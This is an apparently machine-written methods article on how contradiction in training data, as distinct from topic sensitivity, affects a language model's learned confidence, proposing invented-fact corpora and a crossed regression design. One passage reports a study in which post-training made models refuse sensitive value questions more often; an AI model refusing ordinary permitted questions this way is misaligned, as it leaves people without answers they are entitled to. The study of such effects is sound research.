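# How contradiction in training data affects a model's confidence, tested apart from topic sensitivity

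## Why controversy and contradiction are hard to tell apart

A language model is a computer program that predicts text based on a very large body of writing, called the training corpus. The corpus contains disagreements. For example, two encyclopedia articles may give different years for the same treaty, or two newspapers may report different death tolls for the same riot. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and they often give guarded answers to questions about disputed matters.

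A model's answer might be guarded for at least two reasons. The training texts may disagree, so that the model never came to favour one answer strongly. Or the subject may be sensitive, meaning socially or politically charged regardless of the evidence, and the model may have learned to hedge on such subjects in general. In real text, contradiction and sensitivity tend to occur together, because people argue most about charged subjects and write down much of what they argue. One way to separate them is to train a small model on invented facts, so that the experimenter can control how often the text contradicts itself independently of how sensitive the subject is.

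### How a model comes to favour an answer

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts what comes next at each point in an enormous quantity of text. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, says that pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but hasn't been trained as an assistant.

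Post-training includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of texts, and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some outputs and penalise others. Fine-tuning takes little compute, so researchers also use it to add a few new facts to a model that somebody else has pretrained.

A model predicts text by assigning probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each one given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose the prompt is "Maren Tolvik studied at the University of", where Maren Tolvik is an invented person, and the answer "Oskerby" consists of the tokens "Osker" and "by". If the model gives "Osker" a probability of 0.75, and "by" a probability of 0.80 after "Osker", then "Oskerby" has a probability of 0.60. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a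 Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trains small models on mathematics problems that appear in the corpus with both correct and incorrect solutions, and scores each solution in the same way, but adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities.

"Confidence" below means learned confidence, which is how strongly a trained model favours one answer when the prompt contains no text that supports it. In the examples, it is the probability the model assigns to the reference answer, which the experimenter treats as correct. This probability is different from the tone of a reply. A chatbot can assign a probability of 0.95 to one answer and still write that opinions differ, or decline to reply.

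### Two explanations, each with something behind it

Suppose that 60 of 100 mentions in the corpus link Maren Tolvik to Oskerby and 40 link her to somewhere else instead. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, and a model that simply reproduced the proportions in the text (frequency matching) would give Oskerby a probability of 0.60. On this contradiction explanation, low confidence reflects disagreement in the training text.

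Pretraining alone seems able to produce sensible degrees of confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) covers models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights on four sets of questions, and finds that base models which answer directly are mostly well calibrated. In a calibrated model, about 60% of the answers held with confidence 0.60 are right. Even models with fewer than a billion weights do well on this test, which is encouraging for experiments on small models. However, good calibration does not show whether a model is unsure of a fact because texts disagree about it or because hardly any text mentions it.

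Under the rival account, the sensitivity explanation, the model's confidence is affected by how sensitive the subject is. Developers train models to behave differently on charged subjects. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits the company has used in reinforcement learning since early 2024. One trait is discussing different perspectives on controversial political and social topics without taking sides. Its examples include abortion rights, gun control and immigration policy.

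Post-training can make a model refuse sensitive questions much more often. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) gave 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. The instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions (on religious tolerance or the acceptance of gay people, for example) and 12.4% of the benign ones. For one model, OLMo-32B, they measured refusals after successive stages of post-training. It refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after supervised fine-tuning, 18.6% after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. All three versions share the same pretraining, so contradictions in the pretraining text cannot account for the rise.

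That is good evidence that post-training can make a model more reticent on chosen subjects, but weaker evidence about its confidence in facts. When a model refuses to answer, the probability it assigns to an answer may still be high or low. The questions also concerned values, so most of them have no correct answer for a model to be unsure of. Zahraei and colleagues found almost no excess refusal in GPT-5, so the effect is not universal.

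Developers' own aims also make the two explanations hard to separate. Anthropic wants its model to present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and to stay factually accurate on every topic. A model that learns to do the first would hedge more where people disagree, which is roughly where the training texts contradict each other too. Only measurement can show whether it also hedges on plain facts within a charged subject.

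### Four cases, two of them missing

A confound is a factor, mixed in with the one under study, that could produce the same result. In cold countries, for example, burglaries and ice-cream sales rise and fall together over the year because the outside temperature drives both. Topic sensitivity is the confound in testing whether contradiction lowers a model's confidence.

Contradiction and sensitivity can explain the same measurements equally well. In a made-up example, suppose the contradiction rate, which is the share of a fact's mentions that contradict it, is 40% for a corpus's sensitive facts and 5% for its neutral ones. A researcher measures the model's confidence and gets 0.60 on the sensitive facts and 0.95 on the neutral ones. Under the contradiction explanation, these results are expected because confidence equals the share of mentions that support the answer. They are also expected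 under the sensitivity explanation, if the model's confidence is 0.95 by default and drops to 0.60 whenever the subject is sensitive.

Sensitive facts that the texts rarely contradict, and neutral facts that they often contradict, would help distinguish the two explanations. Adding a thousand more sensitive facts at 40% and a thousand more neutral facts at 5% would give very precise estimates of the two averages but would not help us choose between the explanations.

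| Fact | Contradiction rate | Confidence if contradiction is the cause | Confidence if sensitivity is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Neutral | 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sensitive | 5% | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Neutral | 40% | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The top two rows are the ones that ordinary text supplies, and the predictions agree. In the bottom two rows they are reversed.

The truth may of course be a mixture, and the same four cases can measure it. Write *c* for the contradiction rate, let *s* be 1 for a sensitive fact and 0 for a neutral one, and let *w* be the part of the drop in confidence that is due to contradiction. Then a simple mixed account is

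confidence = 0.95 − *w*(*c* − 0.05) − (1 − *w*)(0.35)*s*.

In the top two rows, *c* − 0.05 equals 0.35*s*, so *w* cancels out and the formula gives 0.60 and 0.95 for every value of *w* from 0 to 1. In the bottom two rows, the result depends on *w*. If contradiction accounts for 60% of the drop, the formula gives 0.81 for the sensitive fact at 5% and 0.74 for the neutral fact at 40%.

Those two readings also provide a check on the formula, which requires them to always add up to 1.55. If both came out at 0.95, for example, the formula would be wrong, and the natural interpretation would be that contradiction lowers confidence only when the subject is also charged.

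### Why real text seldom fills the gaps

Controversy and contradiction do sometimes occur separately. Abortion is about as charged a subject as American politics has, but practically nobody disputes that the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade in 1973. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep et al., 2025) gives an example of a contradiction that few people have strong feelings about. François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title 23 years earlier.

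It is hard to know how much contradiction a body of text contains. Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia and ran a search tool that flagged 44 as possibly inconsistent with something else in the encyclopedia. Human checkers confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample, which is a lower bound because the tool may have missed some. The rate also varied by subject, from 5.6% in mathematics to 17.7% in history. Even the mathematics figure is above the overall 3.3%, so the ordering of subjects is probably safer to use than the levels. Contradiction therefore varies with subject even in a fairly well-maintained encyclopedia, and history and mathematics also differ in many other ways.

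These percentages are shares of facts that have at least one contradiction somewhere, whereas the four cases in the table need the share of a single fact's mentions that give a different answer. To measure that share, a researcher has to find every mention of the fact, in whatever wording, and judge each one. Automatic tools can't yet do this reliably. The best fully automatic system in the Wikipedia study scored 75.1% on a measure where guessing scores 50% and perfect sorting scores 100%. People also have trouble confirming that a fact has almost no contradictions, which the "sensitive, 5%" row requires. The annotators looked through an average of 21 passages for each fact they labelled consistent, and Semnani and colleagues still say that nobody can feasibly prove the absence of contradictions across a large corpus.

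Wikipedia is only a small and tidy part of a large model's training data. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) note in *The Future of Facts* that modern corpora are so large that even someone with full access to the data would find it hard to estimate how prevalent a particular fact is. Most outsiders do not have that access, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public information about training data as limited and inconsistent.

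Even if a researcher could learn the contradiction rates, the number of mentions (the exposure count) would complicate the comparison. Roe v. Wade appears in a vast number of documents and the duchy of Châtellerault in very few. If a model were more confident about Roe v. Wade, the cause could be its low contradiction rate or its higher exposure count.

### What invented facts make possible

A synthetic fact is an invented statement that no earlier training text could have contained. One example from Davidson and colleagues is that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. No web page discussed Axzazari before the experiment, so the researcher writes every mention the model will ever see, whether supporting or contradicting. If 95 sentences name Hoibalbali as the cure and 5 name something else, the contradiction rate is exactly 5%. The researcher can raise it to 40%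 by rewriting 35 sentences, which keeps the number of mentions at 100.

Other groups take the same approach with people instead of diseases. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) uses invented biographies, with randomly generated words as the names of birthplaces, universities and companies. A thousand of the people have biographies that conflict about the university or the company, and another thousand have biographies without conflict. Where somebody studied is a neutral topic, so biographies like these can fill the "neutral, 40%" row. The "sensitive, 5%" row requires an invented fact on a charged subject. Davidson and colleagues show that researchers can write such facts, in categories that include politics, religion and societal bias. Filling all four rows in one experiment, with everything else held equal, is called a crossed design.

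Real facts are poorly suited to this test, even when the researcher adds the contradictions by hand. Ordinary pretraining text already contains an unknown number of mentions of any real fact, some of them possibly contradictory, and the researcher's sentences are added to those.

Using invented facts lets a researcher identify what caused a difference in confidence. If two sets of invented facts share the same sentence patterns, exposure count and kind of subject, and differ only in contradiction rate, then contradiction caused any consistent gap in confidence between them, at least in the model the researcher trained.

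It is much harder to draw conclusions about commercial models from these experiments, partly because the training setups are unrealistic. Davidson and colleagues insert their facts after pretraining, in short sentences that state each fact outright, and they do not test the effect directly at pretraining scale. Krestnikov trains models from scratch, but the largest has about 3 billion weights, and the training data consist mainly of mathematics problems.

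Part of the difficulty would remain even if the small model behaved exactly like a large one. Suppose the experiment shows beyond doubt that a 40% contradiction rate lowers confidence to 0.60. A chatbot that is guarded about immigration might be guarded because its training data contains contradictions, or because its developer trained it to be. The refusals of OLMo-32B suggest that the second can happen. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need the contradiction rate in the chatbot's own corpus and measurements of the same model before and after post-training. Outsiders have neither for most commercial models.

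## Building a training corpus with a set contradiction rate

To build a corpus with a set contradiction rate, a researcher invents people or things, gives each a reference answer and one or more rival answers, writes a chosen number of sentences stating each answer, shuffles the sentences and trains a model on them. Most of the difficulty lies in small decisions that change what a contradiction rate of, say, 40% means.

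### From an invented person to a training file

Biographies are a common choice of material. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) builds names from a public database and gives each invented person a birth date, a birth city, a university and a subject of study. The universities come from a list of 200, so with 50,000 people in the training text, each university has about 250 students.

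Rival answers should come from the same list as reference answers. If they came from a separate list, a model could learn that names on that list are usually the minority answer and discount them everywhere. With a single list, a name such as Oskerby is the reference answer for some people and a rival for others.

It also helps to ask a question that has only one answer. Many people attend two universities, so a sentence placing Maren Tolvik at Oskerby and another placing her at Vandrel could both be true. A person has only one birth date, so sentences that give different dates contradict each other. The university example also works if every sentence is about where Tolvik took her only degree.

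The sentences come from templates with a gap for the answer. Kim and colleagues pick seven templates for each attribute. They use six of them to write six paragraphs about the person, five for training and one for later tests in which the prompt contains a biography. The seventh becomes the test question, with wording the model has not seen in training. A model that has only memorised a string of words will tend to fail on this question, so a correct answer is better evidence that it has learned the fact.

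When the corpus contains contradictions, the templates must also be balanced. If "graduated from" always led to Oskerby and "holds a degree from" always led to Vandrel, the model could learn one answer for each phrase, and its confidence would depend on which phrase the test used. The researcher can avoid this by choosing at random, separately for each person, which templates carry the rival. Style needs balancing too. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, wrote conflicting versions of the same biographies in different styles, and found that models favoured the newspaper version over the one written like a novel.

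If the corpus mentions Tolvik's degree 20 times, contradiction rates of 0, 10, 25, 40 and 50% require 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 contradicting sentences. At 40%, for example, 12 sentences name Oskerby and 8 name Vandrel.

Shuffling matters because the order of the sentences can affect which answer a model gives. Davidson and colleagues trained models on ten sentences for each invented fact, then rewrote all ten with a new answer and continued training. Although each answer appeared in ten sentences, the models almost always gave the later one when asked an open question. They still accepted the old answer when asked whether it was correct. If all 8 Vandrel sentences came at the end of the file, the experiment would mostly measure the effect of order.

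A training run may go through the corpus several times. Ten passes over 20 mentions give 200 exposures without changing the contradiction rate, so a reader needs to know both the number of mentions and the number of passes.

### What the rate is a share of

A corpus described as 40% contradictory could be built in at least three ways. Every fact might have 12 mentions that support the reference answer and 8 that contradict it. Or 60% of the facts might always appear with the reference answer and the other 40% always with a false one. Or a program might choose at random for each sentence, with a 40% chance of contradicting the reference answer.

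Krestnikov built corpora of the first two types, with half the solutions wrong. In the paper's "denoising" corpus, each of 5,000 mathematics problems appears once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one, so every problem has a contradiction rate of 50%. In the standard corpus, each problem appears with either a correct or an incorrect solution. The corpus-wide rate is still 50%, but the rate for any one problem is 0 or 100%, unless the generator happens to produce that problem again.

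For invented biographies, a corpus of the second type would contain no contradictions. If all 20 mentions put Tolvik at Vandrel, nothing in the text contradicts this, and nothing outside the text can either, because Tolvik is invented. In mathematics, however, correct solutions to other problems are indirect evidence against a wrong one.

The coin-tossing method gives the intended contradiction rate on average, but most individual facts end up with a different rate. With 20 mentions and a 10% chance of falsifying each, the average fact has 2 contradicting mentions, but about 12% of facts have none and about 13% have four or more. A graph of confidence against the intended rate would therefore group together facts with different actual rates. Recording the actual count for each fact makes it possible to plot confidence against the actual rate instead.

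Kim and colleagues use such chances (1%, 5% and 10%) and also put the contradiction inside a single document. Each document contains two paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order. The program may change details in the first paragraph about a person but not the second, so at the 10% setting no more than about 5% of mentions are false on average. When both paragraphs are in the same document, the model can predict the second answer by copying the first instead of recalling it, so giving each mention its own document is a simpler way to measure learned confidence. Li and colleagues do this in their main experiments, with five texts for one version of a person's life and five for the other.

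The contradiction rate is easy to miscalculate. In a further experiment, they varied how many plain biographies backed each version. In the 9-to-1 setting, the rate was 17% rather than 10%, because each version also had one biography attributed to a made-up source, which brought the count to 10 to 2.

The number of rival answers also affects how far the reference answer leads. Suppose the 8 contradicting sentences about Tolvik all name Vandrel. Under frequency matching, the model gives Oskerby 0.60 and Vandrel 0.40. If the 8 sentences instead name four universities twice each, Oskerby still gets 0.60 but each rival gets only 0.10. The number of rivals matters even more at a contradiction rate of 50%. A single rival ties with Oskerby, which makes the choice of reference answer arbitrary, whereas Oskerby leads each of five rivals by 10 mentions to 2. Krestnikov points out that a model that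 only reproduces frequencies will rank the correct solution above any one wrong solution once the errors take two or more forms. In real disputes, a yes-or-no question has one rival answer, while a disputed death toll may have a dozen.

### Total mentions or supporting mentions

So far the example has kept the total at 20. The alternative is to keep the supporting mentions constant and add contradicting ones. Let *S* be the number of supporting mentions, *R* the number of contradicting mentions and *N* = *S* + *R* the total. The contradiction rate is *c* = *R*/*N*, which gives

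*S* = *N*(1 − *c*).

A researcher who raises *c* must either keep *N* fixed and let *S* fall, or keep *S* fixed and let *N* rise. The table shows both versions. The second uses 18 supporting mentions because that gives whole numbers throughout.

| Contradiction rate | Total fixed at 20: supporting | Total fixed at 20: contradicting | Supporting fixed at 18: contradicting | Supporting fixed at 18: total |
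|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| 10% | 18 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 25% | 15 | 5 | 6 | 24 |
| 40% | 12 | 8 | 12 | 30 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 18 | 36 |

Either choice introduces a confound. If the total is fixed, a model might be less confident at a 50% contradiction rate than at 0% just because half as many sentences name Oskerby. If the number of supporting mentions is fixed, Tolvik's name appears twice as often at 50% as at 0%.

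Replacing supporting mentions of a fact with contradicting ones also reduces its support, which is a serious problem when the counts are low. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, a study of numerical precision in training, Lu and Zhang (2026) built biographies of people who appear between 1 and 256 times and mixed some of them into ordinary web text. Their small models rarely learned a fact from the web mixture if it appeared eight times or fewer, and recall rose from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 appearances. A fact with 10 to 20 supporting mentions, seen in one pass, would be near the low end of that range, so halving its support could lower confidence a good deal even without any contradiction. It would be safer to use 200 mentions per fact and make 20, 50, 80 or 100 of them contradictory, which leaves at least 100 supporting mentions in each case. The thresholds will differ for other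 models, so a pilot run is worthwhile.

Adding facts that are never contradicted would also help separate the effect of contradiction from that of having less support. Alongside the fact with 12 supporting and 8 contradicting mentions, the researcher can include two such facts, one with 20 supporting mentions and one with 12. Suppose (these figures are made up) that confidence is 0.96 for the fact with 20 supporting mentions, 0.90 for the uncontradicted fact with 12, and 0.58 for the contradicted one. Then 0.06 of the drop from 0.96 to 0.58 is due to the missing support and 0.32 to the contradicting sentences. Invented facts are easy to produce, so there is little reason to leave these controls out.

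The length of the training run can also change which quantity is fixed. Krestnikov's denoising corpus has versions with one, two and four random errors per problem. Each version gives the correct solution once per problem, so in the files the number of supporting mentions is fixed while the total grows from two to five. But the main training recipe always lasts 5,000 steps. If the noisier versions used the same recipe, the larger files got fewer passes. The total number of exposures to each problem was then roughly fixed across the three versions, while the correct solution's share of them fell from a half to a fifth.

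### A real design with unequal exposure

*Where Knowledge Collides* studies where conflicts between learned facts show up inside a network. It uses 3,000 biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of the people have one biography each, and the other half have two that contradict each other, so the people with conflicts also have twice as many biographies.

Supporting mentions stay at one while total mentions rise from one to two. GPT-2 XL, one of the four models, went through the data 40 times, so it had 80 exposures to each conflicted person and 40 to each of the others. The extra biography repeats the birth date and birthplace, so the model also gets more training on those. It may also change the subject of study along with the university, because the design treats the two as a pair. In the published example, Niels Cavalli studies Economics at one university and Finance at the other.

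The paper also trains a "clean" version of each model on the same 2,000 people without the contradicting biographies. Comparing the two versions controls for differences between individuals but not for exposure, because a conflicted person has two biographies in the contradictory dataset and one in the clean dataset.

The paper includes a check on exposure. The researchers shuffled the facts from the contradicting biographies, gave them to new people who had no conflicts, and trained another clean model. This controls for the number of biographies and how often each university or company appears, but it doesn't give any consistent person a second biography. The results hardly changed, which supports the paper's findings about which parts of the network matter. A study of confidence would need a different control, in which consistent people have two biographies that state the same facts in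 different words.

Conflicted and consistent people have equal numbers of supporting mentions, but the conflicted people appear in more text overall, which is a confound. If a model is still less confident about them, too little exposure is unlikely to be the reason. The design can probably show that contradiction lowers confidence, but it is less suited to estimating by how much.

### Biographies, invented triplets and wrong sums

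Biographies are easy to scale because one set of templates serves thousands of people. The possible answers are also known in advance. *Where Knowledge Collides* uses 25 universities, so each has 24 possible rivals. But biographical facts such as a birthplace are hard to make controversial.

A triplet consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as a drug, "cures" and a disease. Davidson and colleagues used language models to generate 150 invented triplets on several topics, with ten sentences for each triplet. Triplets can cover almost any topic, but each needs its own relation and its own plausible rivals. Dividing them also leaves small groups. Splitting 150 triplets evenly across five contradiction rates leaves 30 per rate, and splitting those across six topics leaves five per topic at each rate.

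Mathematics is the easiest material to check. Krestnikov's generator verifies its problems with algebra software and can list every wrong solution it can produce, an average of 12 per problem in the main random-error corpus. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) uses an even smaller domain, the 81 sums of two single-digit numbers. For each sum, its program picks one wrong answer from 34 candidates, makes 20 copies and shuffles the file. The program could easily be adapted to produce a set contradiction rate. For example, 12 copies with the right answer and 8 with the wrong one would give a rate of 40%.

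However, a correct sum is not strictly a synthetic fact, because a model can work out 3 + 5 from other sums. The right answer therefore has support beyond its counted mentions, while Oskerby has no such support. If a model's confidence in a correct solution exceeded that solution's share of the mentions, the rules of arithmetic might be the reason, and the result might not carry over to facts that a model can only memorise.

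The designs differ a good deal in the rates they cover. In the table, the number of supporting mentions comes first.

| Design | Mentions of one fact in the file | Contradiction rate | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, main experiments | 5 and 5, mixed | 50% | Fine-tuning |
| *Where Knowledge Collides* | 1 and 1, mixed | 50% | Fine-tuning |
| Kim and colleagues | Set by chance, within documents | At most about 5% on average | From scratch |
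| Krestnikov, denoising | 1 and 1, 2 or 4, mixed | 50%, 67% or 80% | From scratch |
| Davidson and colleagues | 10, followed by 10 with a new answer | 0%, then 100% | Fine-tuning |
| Marques and colleagues | 20, followed by 20 with a false answer | 0%, then 100% | Fine-tuning |

The table has no rates between 5% and 50%, although many real disagreements presumably fall there. Li and colleagues' 9-to-1 setting is in that range, but they used it to teach models which source to trust and measured the effect on other facts.

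### Training from scratch or fine-tuning

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, so it learns only from the researcher's file. Kim and colleagues train an eight-layer model this way in four to six hours on a single graphics processor. The universities on their list can be real because the model has not been trained on any other text about them. The drawback is that the model learns about nothing except the biographies.

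Fine-tuning begins with a model that already handles ordinary language, but that model also has earlier knowledge. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) calls the resulting problem saturation. If the model knows a fact before fine-tuning, it learns little from further sentences about it, so there is little to measure. The paper introduces 5,000 artificial entities, each identified by a number, whose facts are certain to be new. False sums, by contrast, are hard to teach. Marques and colleagues repeat each one 20 times because a single exposure cannot compete with what the model learned in pretraining. That earlier exposure also makes the true contradiction rate unknown, as it is for any real fact.

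Invented facts avoid most of this, but invented names still have associations. "Maren Tolvik" looks Scandinavian, so a pretrained model may favour a Scandinavian-sounding university before it is trained on any text about her. Numbers reduce the problem, as do the random letters in *Where Knowledge Collides*. The paper also excludes any personal name found in OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training text. This filter is sensible for GPT-2 XL but offers less assurance about the other three models, whose training data the paper lists as unavailable.

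Two further precautions take little work. One is to measure the model's confidence in every candidate answer before fine-tuning, as the toolkit of Marques and colleagues does. The other is to build a second file in which Vandrel is Tolvik's reference answer and Oskerby is the rival. Averaging the results from both files should cancel most of any preference the model has for one name.

Fine-tuning on a few hundred sentences can also damage a model. Davidson and colleagues check for this with control questions, such as what cures a real disease. A model that has started to answer "Hoibalbali" to every medical question may seem very confident about Axzazari, but that confidence no longer depends much on the evidence about it.

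Lu and Zhang insert the biographies of 20,000 people into educational web pages and train a model from scratch on the combined text. The biographies make up 7.2% of about a billion tokens. This compromise lets the model learn some ordinary English and still lets the researcher search all the training data for stray mentions of a name.

Testing topic sensitivity as well as contradiction requires a model that has seen ordinary text, either in pretraining or in a mixture like Lu and Zhang's. A model trained only on biographies can't learn which subjects people find charged. Training from scratch on invented facts alone would be the cleanest method if the study tested only contradiction.

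## Varying topic sensitivity separately from contradiction

The four cases described at the start form the smallest possible crossed design, with two kinds of subject and two contradiction rates. The larger version below is a proposal. Searches found no published experiment that varies both factors, although several studies vary one of them.

### A thousand invented facts

The proposed corpus has two levels of sensitivity and five contradiction rates (0, 10, 25, 40 and 50%), which makes ten cells. Each cell holds 100 invented facts, each mentioned 20 times. That comes to 1,000 facts and 20,000 sentences, of which 5,000 contradict a reference answer. Every fact has a single rival answer. The model trains on the corpus ten times, which gives 200 exposures per fact.

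The facts need an attribute that fits charged and neutral subjects equally well. Public inquiries are one option:

- The chair of the Brellin inquiry into gun control was Tolvik.
- The chair of the Corvane inquiry into flood control was Renholt.

The towns, inquiries and people are invented. Each inquiry has one chair, so a sentence that names someone else as chair contradicts the reference answer. The chair's name is a matter of record, like the date of Roe v. Wade, even when the inquiry is about something people feel strongly about, such as guns.

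A researcher could instead use questions whose answers are themselves charged, such as whether an invented immigration policy raised crime. These are closer to real controversies, but a pretrained model may lean towards one answer before it has read anything about the policy. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they tested favoured posts by Democratic politicians in the US over posts by Republican ones. Political leanings would have much less effect on a model's answers about who chaired an inquiry.

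The sensitive facts should also cover many subjects. If all 500 were about gun control, anything unusual about that phrase would look like an effect of sensitivity. With 20 sensitive subjects, 20 neutral ones, and 25 facts per subject, each contradiction rate would include five facts from every subject.

### Making the cells comparable

Sensitive and neutral facts should differ only in their subject, so both kinds use the same 20 sentence templates. The answer comes last in each template, so that the model learns to predict it from the subject.

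Each extra token in a name lowers the probability of the answer. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.90, a two-token name gets 0.81 and a four-token name 0.66. A researcher can keep name length from affecting the comparison by drawing the answers for both kinds of fact from one list of names with equal token counts. Anyone testing several models has to repeat the count for each one, because the same invented name can split into a different number of tokens. The eight models that Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned, for example, have vocabularies ranging from about 100,000 to 262,000 tokens.

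The subject phrases also need to be matched for familiarity. "Gun control" and "flood control" are similar in form, but ordinary text presumably mentions the first far more often. Exact matching is probably impossible because people write so much about charged subjects, but the researcher can at least choose neutral subjects that are also common, such as road repairs or school meals.

If the model's average confidence before training differs between cells, reassigning the names can even it out. Building a second corpus with the topics swapped is safer, so that Brellin investigates flood control and Corvane investigates gun control. Each town and chair then appears once with a sensitive topic and once with a neutral one.

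The sensitivity label depends on a judgement about how people react to a subject, so human raters should check it before training. They could see the 40 subjects in random order and give each one two ratings. The first is how strongly people would argue about the subject, whatever the evidence. The second is how much the rater would expect records to disagree about who chaired an inquiry into it. The researcher wants subjects that differ widely on the first rating and hardly at all on the second.

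Raters will not agree perfectly. In the study by Osman and colleagues, two annotators independently judged whether 200 political posts were controversial, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Their initial agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model would be cheaper but less reliable, since the best of eight models found only 65% of the posts that the annotators had labelled controversial. With only 40 subjects to rate, there is no need to save money by replacing people with a model.

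The raters should come from the country whose controversies the study covers. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) classifies euthanasia as controversial and national parks as uncontroversial for English-language questions about the United States, but a list for another country might well differ.

### A regression for the ten cells

Let *q* be the model's confidence in the reference answer and *c* the contradiction rate, and let *s* be 1 for a sensitive fact and 0 for a neutral one. A suitable model is

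logit(*q*) = *a* + *b*·logit(1 − *c*) + *g*·*s* + *d*·*s*·logit(1 − *c*).

The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. It is 0 when *p* is 0.50, about 2.2 when *p* is 0.90 and about −2.2 when *p* is 0.10. Frequency matching, where *q* equals 1 − *c* for every fact, is a straight line on this scale, with *b* equal to 1 and the other three coefficients equal to 0.

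The coefficient *b* measures how contradiction affects the model's confidence about neutral facts. If *b* is 0, contradiction has no effect. If it is between 0 and 1, confidence responds less to the balance of mentions than frequency matching requires. If it is above 1, the model exaggerates the majority answer.

The coefficient *g* is the gap between sensitive and neutral facts at a contradiction rate of 50%, where logit(1 − *c*) is 0. At any other rate the gap is *g* + *d*·logit(1 − *c*), so *g* is not the gap for facts that nobody disputes.

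The coefficient *d* is the difference in slope. Confidence in sensitive facts depends less on how many mentions support them if *d* is negative, and more if *d* is positive.

The formula needs an adjustment at a contradiction rate of 0, because logit(1) is infinite. A common remedy is to add half a mention to each side, which replaces 1 − *c* with

(supporting mentions + 0.5) / (total mentions + 1).

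For an uncontradicted fact this gives 20.5/21, or 0.976, which has a logit of 3.71. The same formula should apply at every rate, so that uncontradicted facts get no special treatment.

The table shows how two different effects of sensitivity would look, with *a* at 0 and *b* at 1. The starting figures are made up, and the rest are calculated from them.

| Contradiction rate | Smoothed logit(1 − *c*) | Neutral fact | Sensitive fact, *g* = −0.5, *d* = 0 | Sensitive fact, *g* = 0, *d* = −0.3 |
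|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.71 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 1.04 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The two sensitive columns are almost the same at 10% contradiction but 12 points apart at 50%, so a shift would be hard to distinguish from a change of slope in an experiment with only low contradiction rates.

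Smoothing places the uncontradicted facts far from the rest on the logit scale. They account for about 59% of the spread in the predictor, so they largely determine the slope. Their position is also somewhat arbitrary, since counting all 200 exposures instead of the 20 mentions would move them from 3.71 to 5.99 and barely move the others. The researcher should therefore fit the regression again without the uncontradicted facts and treat *b* and *d* with suspicion if they change much.

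The definition of *q* also affects what *g* can show. Here *q* is the probability of the reference answer. It could instead be the correct share, which is that probability divided by the summed probability of the reference answer and its listed rivals. But at a contradiction rate of 50%, the two competing names are interchangeable, so the average logit of the correct share must be about 0 for both sensitive and neutral facts. *g* is then 0 by construction, and only *d* can detect an effect.

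When the regression is fitted to the plain probability, *g* can be negative because the model may move probability from both names to other text, perhaps a phrase such as "a matter of dispute". Suppose that a fifth of the probability moves this way whenever the subject is sensitive. Fitting the regression to those figures gives about −0.24 for *g* and −0.55 for *d*, even though the balance between the two names has not changed. To detect this, the regression can be fitted twice, once to the plain probability and once to the correct share. If *d* is negative for the plain probability but zero for the correct share, the model has only moved probability away from the two names.

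A hundred facts per cell should be enough to detect a moderate effect. If facts in the same cell vary with a standard deviation of 1 on the logit scale, the standard error is about 0.09 for *g* and 0.05 for *d*. These figures are optimistic because they assume the facts are independent. Facts about the same subject may be correlated, and random variation in a training run can affect all the facts in it. So the regression should allow for differences between subjects, and the researcher should repeat the training, reshuffling the names and cells each time.

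### Experiments that vary one factor

Davidson and colleagues cover the widest range of topics. Their 150 invented facts fall into six equal categories, all on matters that people debate in public: religion, politics, science, medicine, societal bias and society in general. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, proposed the relationships, invented names to fit them and wrote the training sentences. The pipeline gave it a list of its earlier proposals in each category so that it wouldn't repeat them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then removed overlaps between the invented names, because these could have put conflicting information about the same thing into the training text. The contradiction rate was therefore 0% in every category while the models first learned the facts.

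The appendix plots accuracy over the course of training for each category. Accuracy rose steadily in all six categories, and no category was systematically harder to teach. The models learned the categories in a broadly similar order and at broadly similar speeds. In nearly every category and model, the model could recognise the right answer before it could produce it. Accuracy on control questions about real things stayed close to its starting level throughout.

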